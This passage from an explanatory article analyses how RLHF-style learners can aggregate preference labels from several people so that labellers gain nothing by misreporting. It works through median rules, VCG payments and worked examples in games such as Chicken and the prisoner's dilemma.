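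This works only if a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the rest. Estimation error also leaves some incentive to lie. The gain from lying is at most proportional to $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels per person and $\kappa_i$ measures how well person $i$'s data cover all policies. The data must cover all policies, not just the best one, because a lie could steer the learner towards any policy.

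The welfare lost is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy and logarithms are left out. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the loss vanishes with enough labellers and enough labels from each. But that requires the median weight to approach the mean as more people take part, which it need not do. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 2, the mean is 0.2 and the median is −1. The method then minimises a feature that it ought to maximise, however many people it asks.

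With only two players, the first term is large and there is no middle report. Averaging the two weights would again reward exaggeration. Taking the lower weight is safe, but then the policy provides a feature only if both players want it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, such as those that pick an option that beats every other in a majority vote, but these are also of little use with only two voters.

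### Charging for influence

Payments avoid the $1/k$ limit. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

In the setting Park and colleagues study, each labeller divides 100% among the possible answers instead of choosing one. Suppose one labeller's honest view of two answers is 60–40 and everyone else's is 20–80. A rule that takes the lowest share given to each answer and rescales the results to 100% produces 33–67. The first labeller can move the result to their own 60–40 by reporting 87–13. Park and colleagues instead choose the result with the smallest total distance from the reports, and charge each labeller for the extra distance their report causes for the others. They prove that honest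 reporting is then each labeller's best strategy and that the result maximises welfare.

A VCG mechanism choosing among policies A, B and C picks A. Ana pays 3.5, because without her Ben would get 4.5 instead of 1. Ben pays nothing. He could exaggerate until the mechanism chose C, but he would then pay 5.5 for a gain of 3.5.

Ana's payment has to go to someone outside the pair, because if Ben received it, he would have a reason to overstate his loss. After the payment, the two have 7.5 between them, less than the 9 they would get from C with no mechanism. Whether that counts as a welfare loss depends on who collects the money and what they do with it.

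Park and colleagues also assume that a labeller's dissatisfaction and the charge are in the same units, which preference labels alone can't establish. Charging people for feedback is unusual, though they suggest that a government could do it through taxes, or an AI company through lower pay for labelling. Their experiments don't test the payments.

### When the labellers' agents also play each other

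The results of Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz, Park and their colleagues concern one shared policy that takes effect once the system has chosen it. In a game, each player's agent acts separately, so the learner may also need an outcome from which nobody wants to deviate, and this requirement conflicts with honest reporting.

No learner that always returns an equilibrium of the reported game and uses no payments can be strategyproof. In Chicken, either player can falsely claim that a crash is worth 3 to them, which leaves the reported game with only one equilibrium and gives the liar a reward of 7. To remove the incentive to lie, the learner would have to give both players 7 when they are honest, which is impossible because their rewards never add up to more than 12. The same is true for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, because the lie leaves only one of those as well.

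In Wojtowicz and colleagues' terms, a player's report should only determine which option they get from a menu. When the learner looks for an equilibrium, Ana's report also changes the menu itself, because it determines which of Ben's actions count as sensible responses.

A coin toss between the two players' favourite outcomes is strategyproof, and in Chicken it is also stable. Each player gets 4.5 on average, compared with 5.25 in the best correlated equilibrium and 6 if both yield. But the stability is a coincidence and doesn't hold in the prisoner's dilemma, where Ana's favourite outcome has Ben cooperate while she defects, and Ben would refuse to cooperate.

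VCG payments have the same problem. In Chicken, the mechanism would assign both players to yield and charge each of them 1, leaving each with 5. Both would label honestly, but either could still disobey. After paying, Ana could dare while Ben yields and finish with 6. To prevent this, the operator would have to control the agents, or detect and fine disobedience.

Limiting the mechanism to correlated equilibria, where no player gains by disobeying, gives players a reason to lie again. With honest labels, the best plan has a total reward of 10.5. Suppose Ana claims that she gets 7, not 6, when both yield. She then seems willing to yield whenever Ben does, so the learner no longer has to let Ben dare sometimes to get her to yield. It picks a plan in which both yield two-thirds of the time and Ana alone dares the rest of the time. The true total rises to 11, with 6.33 for Ana and 4.67 for Ben.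 VCG payments leave each player with the total minus an amount they can't influence, so Ana keeps the extra 0.5. She can do better still by daring every time. The usual proof that honesty is optimal under VCG fails because it assumes a fixed set of outcomes, but Ana's report changes which plans appear to be equilibria.

The guarantees therefore carry over most directly when one operator controls every agent and treats the joint policy as the shared policy. Even then, the median method rarely applies, because it needs features that a policy can set independently, and the probabilities of a game's outcomes can't be set independently when they must add up to 1. The condition holds if each player's reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action, but a one-step game of that kind involves little strategic interaction.

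If the agents remain independent, the learner could take its labels from outside judges, who have nothing to gain from one player's success, but it is difficult to get judges to make an effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, a family of payment schemes that elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. The simplest versions pay people for agreeing with one another. That could work for several judges who all label on Ana's behalf, but not for Ana and Ben labelling for themselves, because the learner needs to know where they disagree.
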